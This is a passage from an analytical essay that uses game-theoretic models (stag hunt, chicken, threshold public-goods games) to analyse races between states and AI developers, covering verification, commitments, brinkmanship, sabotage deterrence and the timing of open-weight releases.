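| None: the view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Being first brings less power than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

P falls because a race raises several separate risks, from nuclear instability to misuse, and many of them need political responses that take time. Racing also makes safety testing less useful, since a developer that would lose too much by stopping gains little from learning that its system is unsafe. T falls because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and the rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project.

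These two changes only lower T to equal R. The game becomes a stag hunt when R rises from 3 to 5, and that step is the least secure. Part of the increase comes from benefits of active cooperation, such as lower military tension, which two states that merely decline to race might not get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

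Neither argument covers the case where one side is well ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, from May 2026, models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win, so if both pause, the winner will be safe. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C to both states, and in the winner-takes-all version, losing to a safe winner is worth 0.

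With two equally capable states and fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, the paper's formulas imply that both states race if C is below 1.6, face a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and each pause whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. In the LessWrong model, with the same 15 percent risk, the stag hunt begins only when doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The paper's threshold is lower because a state that pauses alongside its rival keeps an even chance of winning.

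Now suppose that the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both moved at the same pace, and that C is 2. The laggard races, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The frontrunner still prefers to pause. Reassuring the laggard would achieve nothing, since it races even when sure the frontrunner will pause. Sharing the gains would work better, because the laggard would pause too if a safe loser got half as much as the winner.

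States act on how harmful they think losing control of AI would be, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents evidence that this perceived harm is rising. The evidence includes open letters, polls of Americans and the founding of government safety institutes. It shows wider concern, but not how Washington or Beijing weighs a catastrophe against a military lead. In the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven judges from current investment and rhetoric that the major powers still see more to gain than to lose from racing, and says its model does not predict a pause.

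### Giving each side reason to expect restraint

In a stag hunt, information can produce much of the restraint that fines produce in a prisoner's dilemma. Verification raises q, the probability each developer assigns to the others holding, without changing the payoffs.

Suppose a state starts out 50 percent confident that its rival is holding. If p is 15 percent, the state needs to be 63 percent confident to hold as well. A clean inspection is just enough to raise its confidence that far if the inspectors never raise false alarms and would find a secret project 42 percent of the time. If p is 11 percent, the state needs 90 percent confidence, and the inspectors would have to find a secret project about 89 percent of the time. Weak inspections are enough only when both sides think the danger is well above p*.

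Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may threaten the other's security. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could control AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since it would probably need enormous data centres that rivals could observe from outside. States could protect some secrets by keeping those centres separate from the computers that run military AI. They accept that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make this approach harder.

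Published weights are easy to detect, but by then it is too late to prevent the release, and internal deployment may leave no public trace. Reassuring other developers that a company will do neither would probably require inspectors inside the company, with access before it decides whether to release or deploy.

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to hold if the other side holds. It removes the danger of being the only one to hold, if it takes effect only when both sides have signed and each can check on the other. Each side then chooses between joint restraint and no deal, and in a stag hunt it has no reason to cheat afterwards. Some heads of AI laboratories have made a weak form of this commitment by saying publicly that they would pause if others did. Timing can still cause trouble. In a model that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 468*, faster news of a rival's pause can tempt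 each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

An actor can also reassure a rival through its conduct, for example by delaying a profitable release, if an actor determined to race would be less willing to delay. If a cautious actor would always delay and one determined to race would do so half the time, seeing a delay should raise the rival's confidence that the actor is cautious from 50 to 67 percent. A gesture that sacrifices nothing, and that both types would make, should leave that confidence unchanged.

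Opinions differ on whether mutual restraint needs enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think that rational states would have little reason to cheat, and that fear of the resulting conflict may be enough to stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want strong penalties available, particularly if racing is more appealing than they suppose. The second view is more cautious, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government's private estimate of p is above p*.

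### Different views of the danger and the prize

The two sides may also disagree about p. Suppose both consider doom nine times as bad as winning is good, but A puts its probability at 20 percent and B puts it at 5 percent. B expects 0.5 from building alone and 0 from joint restraint, so by its own estimate it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will build. If A knows this, A will build too, because it expects −1.8 from joining the race and −2.6 from holding alone. One side's optimism is then enough to make both build, and even perfect inspections wouldn't prevent this, because they would only confirm to A that B is building.

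The remedy in this case is shared evidence about the risk. Both sides must find it convincing, and each must know that the other does. If B privately raises its estimate to 20 percent but A still thinks B is at 5 percent, A will build. In game theory, a fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Joint tests with published results come closer to creating common knowledge than separate secret briefings do, though the two sides may still interpret the results differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the cost of catastrophe as a fact that both states share and leaves differing beliefs for later work.

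Leaders might also value winning much more than the examples assume. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost indefinitely. If that leader considered winning three times as good as doom is bad, p* would be 75 percent. A company that counts only money could have the same threshold. It cannot lose more than its own value in a catastrophe, so if winning would add three times that value, it would want to build alone at any risk below 75 percent. The stag hunt is therefore a more natural model for governments, or for executives who count their own lives and families, than for such a company.

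*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competing states care more about relative capability than absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat while misaligned AI is a future one. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and concludes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But this measure leaves out catastrophe, so it cannot show whether a large enough danger would change which game the states are playing.

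More troubling, actors may understand the danger and race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable, much as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" put defeat below death. In the economic model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms race once the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Convincing an actor that winning isn't worth the risk may therefore not stop it from racing if it still expects its rivals to race.

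## The case for chicken: someone should yield, and each wants it to be the other

An actor that expects its rival to race should race too in a stag hunt, but should stop in chicken. People who favour chicken as the model think a second release would add so much danger that a developer facing a determined rival does better by holding back, even though it would prefer the rival to yield.

### When a second release is worse than yielding

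Chicken requires the payoff from yielding alone (S) to be higher than the payoff when neither side yields (P). The race in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* doesn't meet this condition, because a second builder adds no danger. The same may be true of publishing weights that help someone design a pathogen, since a second set of equally capable weights adds little to what misusers can already do. Yielding also has to make disaster less likely, but it doesn't in the race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where even the prospect of a very severe disaster deters nobody.

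Two changes to the LessWrong model can produce chicken. Suppose each system has its own independent chance p of causing doom, and losing safely costs the loser nothing. Doom is still nine times as bad as winning is good. If p is 8 percent, the payoffs are:

| Payoff | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T (builds alone) | 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 | 0.20 |
| R (neither builds) | | 0 |
| S (only the other builds) | −0.08 × 9 | −0.72 |
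| P (both build) | 0.92² × 1/2 − (1 − 0.92²) × 9 | −0.96 |

This chicken ordering holds for any p between about 5.3 and 10 percent. The range shrinks to between 8.1 and 10 percent if losing hurts half as much as winning helps, and disappears if losing hurts as much as winning helps. Chicken therefore fits two companies, or two states on decent terms, better than it fits enemies that each fear being at the other's mercy.

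### Who gives way

Suppose the payoffs are the ranks from the table of five games, so that T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1. There are two equilibria in which neither actor randomises, and in each of them exactly one actor releases. The payoffs don't determine which one, because the actors are in identical positions.

The game also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Let y be the probability that B releases. A expects 4(1 − y) + y, or 4 − 3y, from releasing, and 3(1 − y) + 2y, or 3 − y, from holding. The two payoffs are equal at y = 1/2. The same calculation applies to B, so each actor releases with probability one half. Both release a quarter of the time, both hold a quarter of the time, and only one releases half the time. Each actor expects 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both held.

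The probabilities can also describe what each actor believes about a rival whose intentions it doesn't know, so this can happen even if nobody chooses at random.

The one in four depends on treating the gaps between the ranks as equal. In general,

y = (T − R)/[(T − R) + (S − P)].

If P is −6 instead of 1, each actor releases with probability 1/9, and both release about 1 percent of the time. In the doom example, each actor builds 46 percent of the time and both build 21 percent. A worse disaster makes joint release rarer, but it can still happen by chance.

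### Commitment and brinkmanship

A driver can win at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it. The other driver must then swerve or crash. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes the same idea in international politics, where a state can make a threat believable by committing itself to carry it out, for instance by staking its honour on doing so.

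Large, visible investments can commit a developer to release. A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, or has promised customers a product by a certain date, loses something by holding, although money already spent is not in itself a reason to release. If this loss is 1.5, A's payoff from holding falls from 3 to 1.5 when B holds and from 2 to 0.5 when B releases, while its payoffs from releasing stay at 4 and 1. Release is now A's dominant strategy, and B, whose payoffs have not changed, holds. By lowering its own payoffs from holding, A gets its best outcome, in which it releases and B holds.

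Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this plan to argue that a country that paused alone would hand China an enormous advantage. That follows if the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If the game is chicken, an investment that truly commits China to building is a reason for the other side to hold back.

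Commitment fails if the rival doesn't learn of it in time, and it is disastrous if both sides commit at once. Since the advantage goes to whoever commits first, both have a reason to hurry.

An actor can also gain by seeming not to care about the crash. Schelling remarks that threats often cannot control madmen or small children. With the ranks as payoffs, B should hold if it thinks A is more than 50 percent likely to release. A cautious developer can therefore benefit from a reputation for recklessness, because its rival is more likely to hold. Reputation also makes yielding less attractive, because an actor that gives way once may face bolder rivals next time.

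Nuclear strategists had a harder credibility problem, since a state cannot plausibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains Schelling's solution. A state can take steps that raise the risk of events getting out of control, without deciding to go to war. Its opponent can then back down or accept a slightly greater risk and hold on. This continues until one side finds the risk too high and backs down, or the disaster happens. Strategists call this brinkmanship. States don't have to enjoy taking risks to do it, and Powell stresses that they usually do it with great reluctance.

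Powell defines a state's *resolve* as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. In the notation used here, an actor that can win by standing firm should accept a risk of joint disaster up to (T − S)/(T − P). With T = 4, S = 2 and P = −16, this limit is 2/20, or 10 percent. Resolve rises if winning is worth more or yielding is worse, and falls if the disaster is worse.

A crisis occurs only when the balance of resolve is unclear and each side can hope that it is the more determined. If both sides knew which of them had more resolve, the less resolute side would back down before running any risk, because it would have to back down eventually anyway. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that leading officials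 in that crisis thought nuclear war could come without either side deciding to start one, and were willing to accept some risk of it.

AI developers could drift into something similar by shortening safety tests or giving AI agents wider permissions, each hoping that the other will slow down first. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off between power and risk to standard accounts of brinkmanship, which give military strength almost no role. AI seems to involve the same trade-off. A larger training run may bring a state closer to disaster, but it can also make the state stronger, which is a reason to continue even if the rival shows no sign of yielding.

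### The case for pausing from behind

If somebody should yield, the actor that is behind looks like the obvious candidate. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on an online forum, sets out the argument for a race to superintelligence between two actors. A laggard that cannot win might as well lose to a leader that has time to be careful. It should therefore stop and give the leader convincing evidence that it has stopped. This is the laggard's best move under four conditions:

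- The laggard cannot catch up if both actors continue at their current speeds.
- The leader will not slow down out of caution by enough for the laggard to overtake it.
- The laggard would rather live under a victorious leader than see an AI take over.
- The first actor past some threshold of capability will control the world, so second place brings no prize worth racing for.

The leader should then pause too if it would notice the laggard restarting, could stay ahead by restarting at the same time, and sees no chance that a new technical approach will let the laggard overtake it during the pause.

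Neither actor has to believe that the danger is high. Suppose a pause by the leader would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 15 percent, and the laggard thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader will pause if the laggard does. The laggard's pause then lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. The laggard gives up nothing by pausing, because it was going to lose anyway.

That last assumption makes the situation easier than chicken, where the actor that yields gives up something it could have had. A real laggard is seldom sure it has no chance. It may also think the leader is so bad that an AI takeover would be preferable, in which case the post's argument fails. With more than two actors, everyone except the leader has to pause.

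*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches nearly the opposite result. According to its formulas, the same frontrunner, which would win 88 percent of the time at equal pace, will pause even against a laggard that is certain to race, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard will pause against a racing frontrunner only if a catastrophe is more than 16 times as bad.

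A frontrunner that pauses still wins 62 percent of the time. A laggard that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 14.6 percent, because the frontrunner will probably win and its system is as unsafe as before. The paper calls the case where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races "Subversion".

The two arguments differ mainly over whether the leader reacts. In the paper's model, both states choose once, so a laggard cannot persuade the leader to pause too by pausing first. The case for pausing while behind therefore depends on the leader seeing the pause and having time to respond. In May 2026, the post's author wrote that they mostly no longer agreed with it, partly because AI progress might not be smooth enough and partly because a short pause would probably not allow enough time to solve alignment.

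### Acquiesce, agree or coerce

A state that is behind may still be unwilling to accept defeat. If it has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it considers this a threat, it faces the *rival AI deployment problem*. It can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or try to coerce the rival into stopping.

Acquiescing is the equivalent of yielding in chicken. It avoids a fight but lets the rival decide what safety precautions to take and how to use the AI. Great powers seldom accept such a threat quietly, but the United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb.

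An agreement could require safety tests before deployment and limit what the AI may do, for example by allowing medical research and excluding weapons design. But the rival would have to prove it is complying, which is difficult. Coercion ranges from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes. It doesn't require the rival's consent, but it may lead to war and often only delays the rival. The Stuxnet cyberattack, for instance, set back Iran's nuclear programme without ending it.

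An agreement looks like the least bad of these choices, but a rival that expects to win has little reason to sign one unless it expects trouble without one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer that reason. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that might win permanent dominance or lose control of its AI, and they think the threat of sabotage will deter such projects. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

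The sabotage would start with espionage and could escalate to secret tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and missile strikes on data centres. A state could try to protect a data centre by burying it, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would make construction take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, they want rivals to make their escalation steps clear, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

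MAIM is an attempt to make the other side yield, but its first stage isn't really chicken. A threat in chicken is hard to believe because carrying it out hurts the actor that made it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. A state would sabotage a rival's project because it wanted the project stopped. If sabotage is effective and has few downsides for the state, it is that state's best reply, and no contest of nerve is necessary.

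The chicken payoffs appear one step later, when the builder, whose project has been sabotaged, can back down or hit back. Each side now wants the other to give way, and war is the worst outcome for both. Suppose the builder gets 10 if it hits back and the rival relents, −2 if it accepts the sabotage and −100 in a war. It should hit back only if it is at least 89 percent sure that the rival will relent. Suppose the rival gets −50 if the builder achieves dominance, −1 if its sabotage works and −100 in a war. It should sabotage the project unless it thinks the chance of war if it does so is about 50 percent or more.

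The rival has more resolve in this example because it is defending its survival, while the builder would lose only a project. If both sides know this, the builder should yield early. This is the best argument for MAIM, but it fails if the builder also thinks its survival is at stake, perhaps because it expects the rival to build superintelligence next.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims, with the United States as the builder and China as the rival. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely. The second is that China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States will respond by backing down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying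 these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that the argument can fail at several points even if each claim is more likely true than false. Delaney adds that the United States would find it easier to back down if China agreed to slow its own AI development.

Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, since it loses the project either way, so it might as well try. With the payoffs above, and 0 for never starting, the builder should start if it has more than a one in six chance of escaping sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because it would make the builder spend heavily on protection and could steer it towards less dangerous methods. This seems right,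 but the threat would then only slow a determined builder, not make it yield.

The threat also needs a trigger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares MAIM with an earlier proposal for states to destroy data centres that violate an international moratorium. That proposal assumes outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as the red line, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague red line can deter, as American threats against destructive cyberattacks seem to.

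### Making it easier to yield

A developer that is certain the other will release does best by yielding, so an agreement about who yields needs less enforcement than a promise that both will hold. Two developers could take turns, or toss a coin before each release. With the ranks as payoffs, each would average 3, compared with 2.5 in the mixed equilibrium. Each also gets 3 if both hold, but either could then gain by releasing.

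Turn-taking works only if there will be another turn, so it suits a series of model releases better than a race to a system that would give its owner lasting control. It also lets one company release every time, and a single release may seriously harm people outside the two companies. With many actors, they would have to agree on how many may release as well as which ones.

A side payment can make the roles more equal. If the actor that releases alone pays 1 to the actor that holds, both get 3, and releasing alone is no better than joint restraint. The payment could be revenue, early access to the model or a share in the company. It should go only to an actor that holds, or the actor could collect it and release anyway. If an outside party pays instead, raising S from 2 to 3 while T stays at 4, the chance of joint release in the mixed equilibrium falls from 1/4 to 1/9.

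Payments reward anyone who can plausibly threaten to release, and they may be too small to matter to states. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can change the order of the payoffs when survival is at stake.

A developer can also promise in advance to yield. In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building advanced AI first. Such a promise reduces the danger of joint release but also encourages the rival to press ahead. Limiting the promise to careful rivals lessens this drawback, provided the developer can judge how careful they are.

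Uncertainty about resolve can cause a crisis, so direct communication between the two sides is valuable, particularly when sabotage is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. A state could also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, and a hotline would let it ask before it responded. Communication can also reassure the other side. Schelling points out that a threat of destruction deters only if the opponent expects to be spared when it complies. Likewise, a state has to believe that the sabotage will stop if it halts its project.

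### Small steps, and leaders who would rather crash

Chicken describes a single decision to swerve, whereas developers usually build AI in many small steps. Delaney warns that the United States could expand its computing power and training runs so gradually that China never sees a clear moment to intervene. Yielding is the better reply for a side that is certain the other is committed to a dangerous release, but neither side may ever have that certainty. Small risks also add up, so twenty steps that each carry a 1 percent chance of disaster carry an 18 percent chance altogether, which may be more than either side would have accepted at once. But gradual development also lets each side slow down a little and see whether the other does the same.

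A more basic objection is that some leaders might prefer shared ruin to defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit percentage risk. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

For an actor that ranks defeat below ruin, P is above S and releasing is always the better move. If only one actor has this preference, the other should yield and let it win. If both have it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the prospect of disaster will not make either yield. Since an actor can benefit from being thought to have this preference, leaders have a reason to talk as if they prefer ruin to defeat. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence of what they would do.

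## The case for a threshold public-goods game: safety needs enough actors to hold

In a game of chicken, a developer has only one rival to consider. When five or ten developers could release the same capability, one developer's restraint may change nothing, because enough of the others hold back anyway or because too few do. In a threshold public-goods game, uncertainty about whether one's own restraint matters is the main obstacle to holding back. A developer may agree that the capability is dangerous and be willing to give up some benefit for safety, yet still release it because it doesn't expect its own choice to decide the outcome.

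### When one developer's choice matters

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) analysed the basic game in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*. Each of n people can make a fixed contribution, and everyone benefits if enough of them do. In the release decision, a developer contributes by holding back the capability. Every developer gains b if at least k of the n hold. A developer that holds loses c, mostly in revenue, even if fewer than k hold.

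Its choice matters only if exactly k − 1 of the others hold. In that case the developer is *pivotal*: safety survives if it holds and fails if it releases. If fewer of the others hold, safety fails anyway, and if more hold, it survives anyway. A developer that cares about its own payoff therefore holds only if

(chance of being pivotal) × b > c.

With b = 10 and c = 2, a developer needs a better than 20 percent chance of being pivotal. If each of the others holds independently with probability p, that chance is

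C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k−1) × (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 holders from the n − 1 other developers.

Under this rule, the familiar excuse for releasing, that somebody else would have done it anyway, is a claim that the chance of being pivotal is small. That claim can be correct. Suppose safety needs all five developers to hold, and each of the other four is independently 50 percent likely to do so. The chance that all four hold is only 6 percent, so holding brings an expected benefit of about 0.6 and a loss of 2. But if all five reason this way, all five release, and each ends up worse off than if all had held.

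In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by releasing, whatever the others do. In the threshold game, restraint is worth either nothing or 10 to a developer, depending on what the others do. Restraint can therefore be the better choice, but only if b (its value when the developer is pivotal) is larger than c (what the developer gives up by not releasing). A company that bears little of the harm may have a b of 1, and it would release even if it were certain to be pivotal.

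### All five, or three out of five

Suppose first that k = 5, as when a single published copy gives everyone the capability. If all five developers hold, each gets 8. If one of them releases, it gets 0, so universal holding is an equilibrium. A developer that holds while the others release gets −2, so universal release is an equilibrium too. This is a five-player stag hunt. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, likewise describe the case k = n as an assurance problem, in which people contribute if they are sure enough that the others will too.

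There is also an equilibrium in which each developer holds with the same probability p. Each developer's chance of being pivotal must then equal 20 percent, so p^4 = 0.2 and p is about 0.67. All five hold only 13 percent of the time. This equilibrium is better read as a tipping point than as a forecast. If each developer thinks each of the others is slightly more than 67 percent likely to hold, it prefers to hold, and confidence can build until all five do. If its estimate is slightly below 67 percent, it prefers not to hold, and confidence collapses.

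Now suppose that k = 3, perhaps because defenders can cope with the misuse of two unguarded models but not of three. Two developers can release safely, and all five would like to be among them. If exactly three hold, the holders get 8 each and the two that release get 10. No holder wants to switch, since releasing would reduce everyone's benefit to zero. There are ten possible groups of three holders, and the payoffs don't determine which one forms. The developers therefore face a contest like chicken, as well as the stag hunt's problem of getting enough of them to hold.

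If each developer holds with the same probability, the condition becomes 6p²(1 − p)² = 0.2, which has two solutions, 0.76 and 0.24.

| | Safety needs all five | Safety needs three of five |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria without randomising | All hold; all release | Exactly three hold; all release |
| Probability that each holds in the mixed equilibria | 67% | 76% or 24% |
| Chance that enough hold | 13% | 91% or 9% |

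Nöldeke and Peña point out that the higher solution is stable and the lower one is not. Above 76 percent, each developer can probably rely on the others to hold, so some stop holding and the probability falls back. Between 24 and 76 percent, a developer is pivotal often enough to want to hold, so the probability rises. Below 24 percent, each expects too few others to hold, and the probability falls to zero.

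These figures assume that developers decide independently. If the other four always make the same choice and hold half the time, a developer's chance of being pivotal when k = 5 is 50 percent instead of 6 percent, so it should hold. A shared standard that all of them take seriously could link their choices like this. When k = 3, the same link is harmful. The other four either all hold or all release, so the fifth developer is never pivotal and should release.

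Larger groups usually make the problem harder, but how much harder depends on how the threshold changes. The table keeps b at 10 and c at 2.

| Developers | Holders needed | Confidence in each other developer needed to get started | Probability of holding in the best mixed equilibrium | Chance that enough hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| 10 | 3 | 11% | 36% | 77% |
| 10 | 8 | 64% | 89% | 90% |
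| 20 | 12 | Impossible | No such equilibrium | 0% |

Nöldeke and Peña prove that if the number of contributors needed stays the same, the chance of success in the best equilibrium of this kind falls as the group grows. For AI, it may be more realistic to fix the number of releases that defenders can cope with. If that number stays at two, ten developers can do nearly as well as five, but they need much more trust in one another to start holding. If the threshold is a fixed share of the group, the mixed equilibria eventually disappear as the group grows. With 12 holders needed out of 20, the chance that one developer's choice decides the outcome never exceeds 18 percent, so nobody holds unless the developers can agree on who should.

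### Which kind of public good is restraint?

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, considered two alternatives to economists' usual assumption that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it, because one success is enough for all. Hirshleifer found that, compared with the sum rule, people undersupply the good less severely under the weakest-link rule and more severely under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, report laboratory results that fit this ranking.

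People can leave the work to someone else when a single success is enough, but not when everyone's contribution is essential. Hirshleifer uses this difference to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

Barrett (2007) sorts global problems in much the same way in *Why Cooperate?*. Polio eradication is a weakest-link good because the disease survives if one country fails to eliminate it. Diverting an asteroid takes a single best effort. Protecting the ozone layer requires effort from most countries but not all.

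A leaked or copied capability is closest to the weakest-link case, because nobody can make it scarce again. A developer can be the weakest link without choosing to release, because someone may steal its model. Holding therefore includes paying for good security, and a company that is cautious about release but has poor security may contribute less to safety than its policies suggest.

The comparison with polio makes restraint look easier than it is, because eradication can be finished, while holding has to continue for as long as the capability is dangerous. If each of five developers has an independent 95 percent chance of holding in any given year, the chance that all five hold for five years is only 28 percent. Barrett covers agreements on what states ought not to do in a separate chapter on mutual restraint.

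Hirshleifer's more hopeful result also depends on contributors having similar stakes. If one developer gains little from safety, its low contribution sets the level of safety for everyone, however much the others care about it.

If the capability stays on developers' own servers, safety depends roughly on their total restraint, or on whether that total reaches a threshold if defenders can cope with limited misuse. After a leak, the problem may instead become a best-shot game, in which safety depends on the most successful single effort. One developer that finds a fix or a good detection method can share it with everyone, but each would prefer another to pay for the work. An agreement to hold should therefore specify in advance who will pay for the response if the agreement fails.

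### Eighteen days or six months

When a developer withholds a capability that others may release, the length of the delay depends on how many others there are. Suppose n independent sources each release at a rate of one a year, with the same chance of release on any day. The average wait for the first release is 1/n years, and it rises to 1/(n − 1) years if one source drops out.

| Sources | Average wait for first release | Wait if one source holds | Delay gained |
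|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 73 days | 91 days | 18 days |
| 10 | 37 days | 41 days | 4 days |

Restraint by a developer is worth ten times as much with two sources as with five, even though the developer gives up the same amount in both cases. A delay of eighteen days might be long enough to distribute an urgent software patch, but not to develop and manufacture a vaccine. Whether the delay justifies what the developer gives up also depends on whether anyone uses the time.

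Contrary to the independence assumption, one developer's decision to hold can lead others to hold too or to speed up. If one of five developers holds and its example persuades another to do the same, the average wait rises from 73 days to 122. If the remaining four instead each speed up by a quarter to take the first developer's customers, the average wait stays at 73 days.

Models of development races also suggest that restraint by one actor does little to reduce risk and can even increase it. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries, with the leader adopting precautions such as a ceiling on its monthly risk. If the follower keeps racing, these precautions reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the chance of one worldwide, presumably because slowing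 the leader makes a less careful follower more likely to win the race.

### Who does withholding delay?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which people have to wait for a withheld capability, a difference that counting days until the first release ignores. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, or use a comparable model from another country. A volunteer software maintainer often has none of these options. Keeping a model behind a hosted service may therefore delay defenders more than the adversaries it is supposed to stop.

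In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λS and defenders find one at λD. With a discount rate of ρ, the discounted time that a group spends with the capability is

λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)].

Discounted time rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more of it than defenders exactly when the adversaries' rate, λS, exceeds the defenders' rate, λD. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

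The model amounts to applying the pivotality rule to one group of users at a time. A developer's decision affects what a group can do only while the group has no substitute, and the chance of that after t years is e^(−λt). For Commey's rates and a horizon of one year, the chances are:

| Group | Rate of finding a substitute | Chance of still having none after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 39% |
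| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Opportunistic misusers | Close to 0 | Close to 100% |

If the capability is equally useful to all, release therefore adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries. But it adds most to opportunistic misusers, who probably would not have had the capability otherwise. The condition λS > λD does not by itself justify release, as Commey notes.

Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, then after a year release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Even if adversaries find substitutes much faster, at a rate of 2 compared with 0.5 for defenders, they gain slightly more from release when the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders.

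A developer can also give selected defenders an early copy before publishing. This helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

[μ/(μ + λS)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)].

When the defenders' speed is μ = 2.5 and the adversaries' speed is λS = 0.95, a three-month head start works 42 percent of the time. With slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and faster adversaries (λS = 4), a one-year head start works only 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better. Speeding up the defenders can help more than extending secrecy by another month.

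Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: restricted access, a defender-first period, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Open weights with default safeguards are best in 44 percent of combinations and restricted access in 18 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions tested. Restricted access is best in 8 percent of cases with a narrower range and 32 percent with a wider one. The model is therefore more useful for showing what a developer should measure than for choosing a policy.

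Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was previously six to ten months. It roughly indicates how long a closed model stays ahead, but not how quickly a particular adversary can obtain and use a substitute.

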